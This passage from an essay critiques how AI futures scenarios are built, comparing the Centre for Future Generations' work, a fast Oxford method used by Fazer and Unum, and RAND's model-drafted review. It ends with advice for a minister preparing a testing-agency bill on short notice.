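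The Centre states three limits. Its experts did not cover every perspective, and some could not take part throughout. It chose breadth over detail, leaving out most day-to-day disruption and changes in particular sectors. AI also moved faster than the project, and this limit affected the method most seriously. The release from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the AI Action Summit in Paris came after the November sessions, so the team took account of them without structured outside feedback. Because the team rewrote an ending of Take-off at this late stage, one of its most consequential futures probably had the least review.

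The team collected the experts' comments in internal notes, so readers cannot see who prompted which change or what advice the team rejected. The Centre also gives the number of experts as 20 but lists only 18. It thanks Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, for contributing several experts, but nobody on the list has that affiliation, which may account for the missing two. If they asked not to be listed, the omission is understandable, but the Centre could have explained it in a sentence.

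### Faster scenarios

Many decisions must be made in less than eight months. In *MIT Sloan Management Review*, Ramírez and colleagues describe a shortened version of the method that they developed at Oxford. It starts from what they call the ghost scenario, the future that an organisation assumes in its current plans, often without writing it down.

The process has six steps. The team identifies who will use the scenarios, lists the assumptions in the ghost scenario, and chooses three to five of them to challenge. It then researches how each could turn out differently, writes scenarios in which they do, and makes sure that the intended users work with the results. Large language models help with the research and the writing. Two companies adapted the process as follows:

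| | Fazer | Unum Ltd. |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Food | Employee insurance in the UK |
| Starting list | 15 assumptions | 15 topics |
| Chosen for challenge | Three or four assumptions | Two assumptions |
| Main workshop | Two days, 20 senior staff | One day, staff and some outsiders |
| Time taken | Under two months | January to mid-March 2025 |
| Result | About six futures, some of which the team later dropped | The ghost scenario and three alternatives, set in 2040 |
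| Estimated saving on drafting from AI | 50% | 40% |

Unum's two assumptions concerned whether AI would mainly destroy jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Two assumptions and four scenarios look much like the two-by-two matrix, with the company's own expectations in one of the cells. The method is therefore fast partly because, like the matrix, it leaves out every factor except the two on its axes.

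The language models probably contributed less to the speed than the percentages suggest. The percentages are estimates by the four authors, two of whom work at the companies, and the figures cover only the production of written stories and videos. If that takes two weeks of a ten-week project, halving it saves one week. Most of the time saved must come from asking a narrower question.

The sponsor also has more control in this process. At Unum, the strategy director picked the two assumptions and senior management approved them, so an assumption that no manager wanted to question might never have reached the workshop. Unum partly made up for this by inviting a public affairs consultancy and someone who had recently held a senior job at a competitor. The ministry's equivalent would be a hospital manager who is free to say that the whole bill rests on a mistake.

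Unum also showed its executives a three-minute AI-generated video of life in 2040 for each scenario. The authors say this helped the executives reach a shared understanding quickly. But a vivid video may lead a whole committee to overrate the same future. Making equally vivid videos of every scenario, as Unum did, offers some protection against this.

### Reports drafted by language models

RAND gave language models a larger role in its 2026 review of forecasts and scenarios for artificial general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues say the lead researcher supplied outlines and that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the drafts. The text then went back and forth between people and models dozens of times from October to December 2025.

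The researchers report that the models repeatedly gave wrong publication years, attributed quotations to the wrong people, confused separate concepts and made sources sound more certain than they were. At the end, each of the four co-authors independently checked every reference. RAND published the review in April 2026, so checking and peer review took about as long as the drafting. A ministry using models this way would need to budget for checking as well as drafting, or it would risk publishing similar errors.

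Sarma and colleagues believe that working this way let a small team produce a more comprehensive and rigorous synthesis in less time, but they had no human-written version to compare it with. They also say that the process may not be exactly repeatable, because newer models have already replaced the ones they used. The review is therefore hard to repeat, but it is very open about how it was made. A review that used the same tools without disclosing them would look more orthodox, but it would deserve less trust.

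The researchers noticed no pattern of errors biasing the analysis in one direction, but they remained alert to blind spots that several language models might share. This risk is greater for scenarios than for a literature review. A researcher can check a doubtful citation against the original paper, but has nothing to check if no model ever generates a certain future. Models trained on much of the same text may well keep generating AI futures that people have already written about.

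Unum's team reduced the risk of factual errors by asking for arguments for and against each assumption and then reading the sources the model cited. To find a future missing from the model's list, a team needs people who don't start from that list. Officials could write down their own worst and dullest futures before anyone opens a chatbot, which would take about an hour.

### Can "relevance" decide the answer in advance?

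One of the main conclusions of the Centre for Future Generations illustrates the danger of choosing scenarios by relevance. The Centre says that non-disruptive futures are unlikely and that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". Its press release has a stronger headline, *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis*.

The scenarios cannot establish either claim. The team discarded combinations that it considered irrelevant to policy, and a future in which AI changes little would be an obvious candidate for removal. It also chose not to give likelihoods, so the set cannot show that any future is unlikely. And one of the ten endings is not far from business as usual. In Özcan and colleagues' "A Bright Winter", most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 they increasingly see AI as just another tool.

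The Centre replies that even today's AI, once widely used, could change the nature of work and reshape cultural institutions. That is reasonable, but the argument rests on evidence about existing systems. The scenarios only illustrate it, so the headline is wrong to credit them.

Pragmatists can also answer that every team has to select scenarios somehow, since no official will read 512 stories. They are right, and selecting for relevance is harmless as long as nobody takes a scenario's omission as evidence about how likely it is. Keeping at least one dull scenario in every set would help, because someone would then have to ask whether the policy is still worth its cost in that future.

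### Where did judgement come in?

Mixing methods can make it hard to see which decisions came from the procedure and which from the team. The Centre discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and notes that many were more than one of these. An inconsistent combination cannot happen, an implausible one probably won't, and an irrelevant one might happen but would not interest the intended readers. An official who finds a combination missing needs to know why it was discarded, because only the inconsistent ones are safe to ignore.

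RAND's drafting process has a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues say that human judgement guided all the substantive decisions, but also that human and machine work were deeply interwoven at every stage. Their account is unusually full, yet a reader still cannot tell whether a particular emphasis came from a researcher or from a model's first draft.

Defenders of mixed methods can point out that pure methods also hide judgement, in the axes of a two-by-two matrix or the scores of a cross-impact balance. The objection is therefore more to poorly labelled judgement than to mixing methods. A team could add a column to its list of discarded combinations, giving a reason for each and the names of those who decided. The Centre could have done this for its four published exclusions in a few minutes.

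### A small circle of experts

People who write AI scenarios often ask one another for advice, as their published lists of experts and reviewers show. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page names many of those who commented on AI 2027. Together with the Centre's list and the acknowledgements in the RAND review, it reveals these links:

| Person | Own work | Also appears as |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI 2027 | Expert for the Centre; thanked in the RAND review |
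| Eli Lifland | AI 2027 | Expert for the Centre |
| Daan Juijn | The Centre's scenarios | Reviewer of AI 2027 |
| Zershaaneh Qureshi | Convergence Analysis | Expert for the Centre; reviewer of AI 2027 |
| Ajeya Cotra | A widely used forecasting model | Reviewer of AI 2027; thanked in the RAND review |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota | The Canadian exercise | Experts for the Centre |
| Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty | The OECD's capability paths | Experts for the Centre |

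Of the 18 experts on the Centre's list, three are its own senior fellows. Of the other 15, ten had worked for groups that publish AI scenarios or, like Hobbs and Docherty, went on to write some. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep its advice independent of commercial interests. This was sensible, but it may have increased the share of experts from neighbouring think tanks.

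The Centre also received $30,000 from ACX Grants, a programme connected with Astral Codex Ten, the blog of AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander. The grant paid mainly for staff time in early 2026, so it cannot have shaped the original scenarios, but it did support later updates.

This matters when an official treats agreement between projects as confirmation. Suppose she starts with even odds on fast or slow progress, thinks each of two projects has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and finds that both forecast fast progress. If the projects were independent, her probability of fast progress should rise to about 84 per cent. If the second merely repeated the first, it should be 70 per cent. If there is an even chance that the second repeated the first, it should be about 75 per cent, so the second project adds only about 5 percentage points instead of 14.

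One reply is that few people know the subject well, and a team that avoided all of them would write worse scenarios. Reviewers also don't necessarily agree with the drafts they comment on. The reviewers of AI 2027 include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Sarma and colleagues thank Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI will spread slowly through the economy. The projects do not agree on everything either. The Centre took advice from two people who wrote AI 2027 and still published a scenario in which progress stalls.

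These points defend the individual projects well, but they do not make agreement among the projects independent. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that shared social networks can lead forecasters to make the same errors. A ministry that wants an independent second opinion should look for people who appear on none of these lists.

### Positions in between

Most of the dispute is about a pragmatic team's obligations to its readers. At least three proposals do not require the team to adopt a single procedure.

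A foresight team could choose its methods freely and disclose everything it did. Disclosure takes little effort, and without it outsiders have little evidence for judging the work. But it helps only if someone reads it closely. The Centre published its mismatched exclusion rules on a public page, but that did not get them corrected. People also tend to tidy up their reasons afterwards, so a log that the team keeps during the work is better evidence than an account it writes at the end.

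Inviting outside criticism gives people a reason to read a scenario closely. The AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in AI 2027, at least $250 to anyone who changes the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. But the project still decides who has earned the money, and the people most likely to enter already follow the debate. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who might question assumptions that AI specialists share. A ministry could pay two of these outside experts for a few days' work and let them publish their criticism whether or not the scenario team accepts it.

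Scenarios also go out of date, and dated revision deals with this problem. The International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, needed updates in October and November, and had a second edition in February 2026. The Centre also revised its scenarios during its grant. Revision helps users as long as they can still find the old version. If a department tested its budget against the 2025 text and the web page now contains only the 2026 text, nobody can check the test. The Centre's July 2025 PDF solves this for one edition.

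If a team can do only one of these three, outside challenge is probably the best choice, because a critic will demand disclosure anyway and notice what has gone out of date. It is also the least comfortable, which may be why teams more often publish a methods page.

### A minister with three weeks

Suppose the minister must tell the cabinet in three weeks whether to introduce the bill for the testing agency, and asks for scenarios. Neither Fazer nor Unum worked that fast. A purist could fairly advise her to go without, since hurried scenarios may lend authority to whatever she already wanted. But she would then be relying on the bill's own ghost scenario, a single future that nobody has examined, so hurried scenarios only need to be better than that.

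In the first week, the team would read the bill and list its assumptions, which are that a company will apply for approval before releasing a dangerous system, that the country has about four years to prepare the agency, and that a system will change little after approval. The team would not have time to build a full set of scenarios around these assumptions, so it would borrow three from the British government's 2026 set. Open Frontier contradicts the first assumption, because nobody needs permission to download a model, and Take-Off contradicts the second. Slow Burn would serve as the dull case. The team would need to write only one short scenario itself, about a system that changes after approval, and a language model could draft it in an afternoon.

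Officials would spend a day of the second week testing the bill against all four scenarios. In the third week, two critics with no ties to the authors would look for what the team had missed. The team would then send the minister its results with a one-page note on which assumptions it had challenged, who chose them, what it left out, and when someone should redo the work.

Almost nothing in this plan is repeatable, and two critics are a poor substitute for a panel. The scenarios would still be good enough to reveal gaps in the bill, such as the agency's lack of power over a system already on the market, but not to show that the bill is robust. If the cabinet were about to make a commitment it could not undo, the team should advise it to wait or to add a clause requiring a review within a year.

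The minister may also ask the team to drop the Slow Burn scenario because it makes the agency look like a waste of money. The team should refuse. A shortage of time can excuse skipping a Delphi round, but keeping a scenario takes no extra time.
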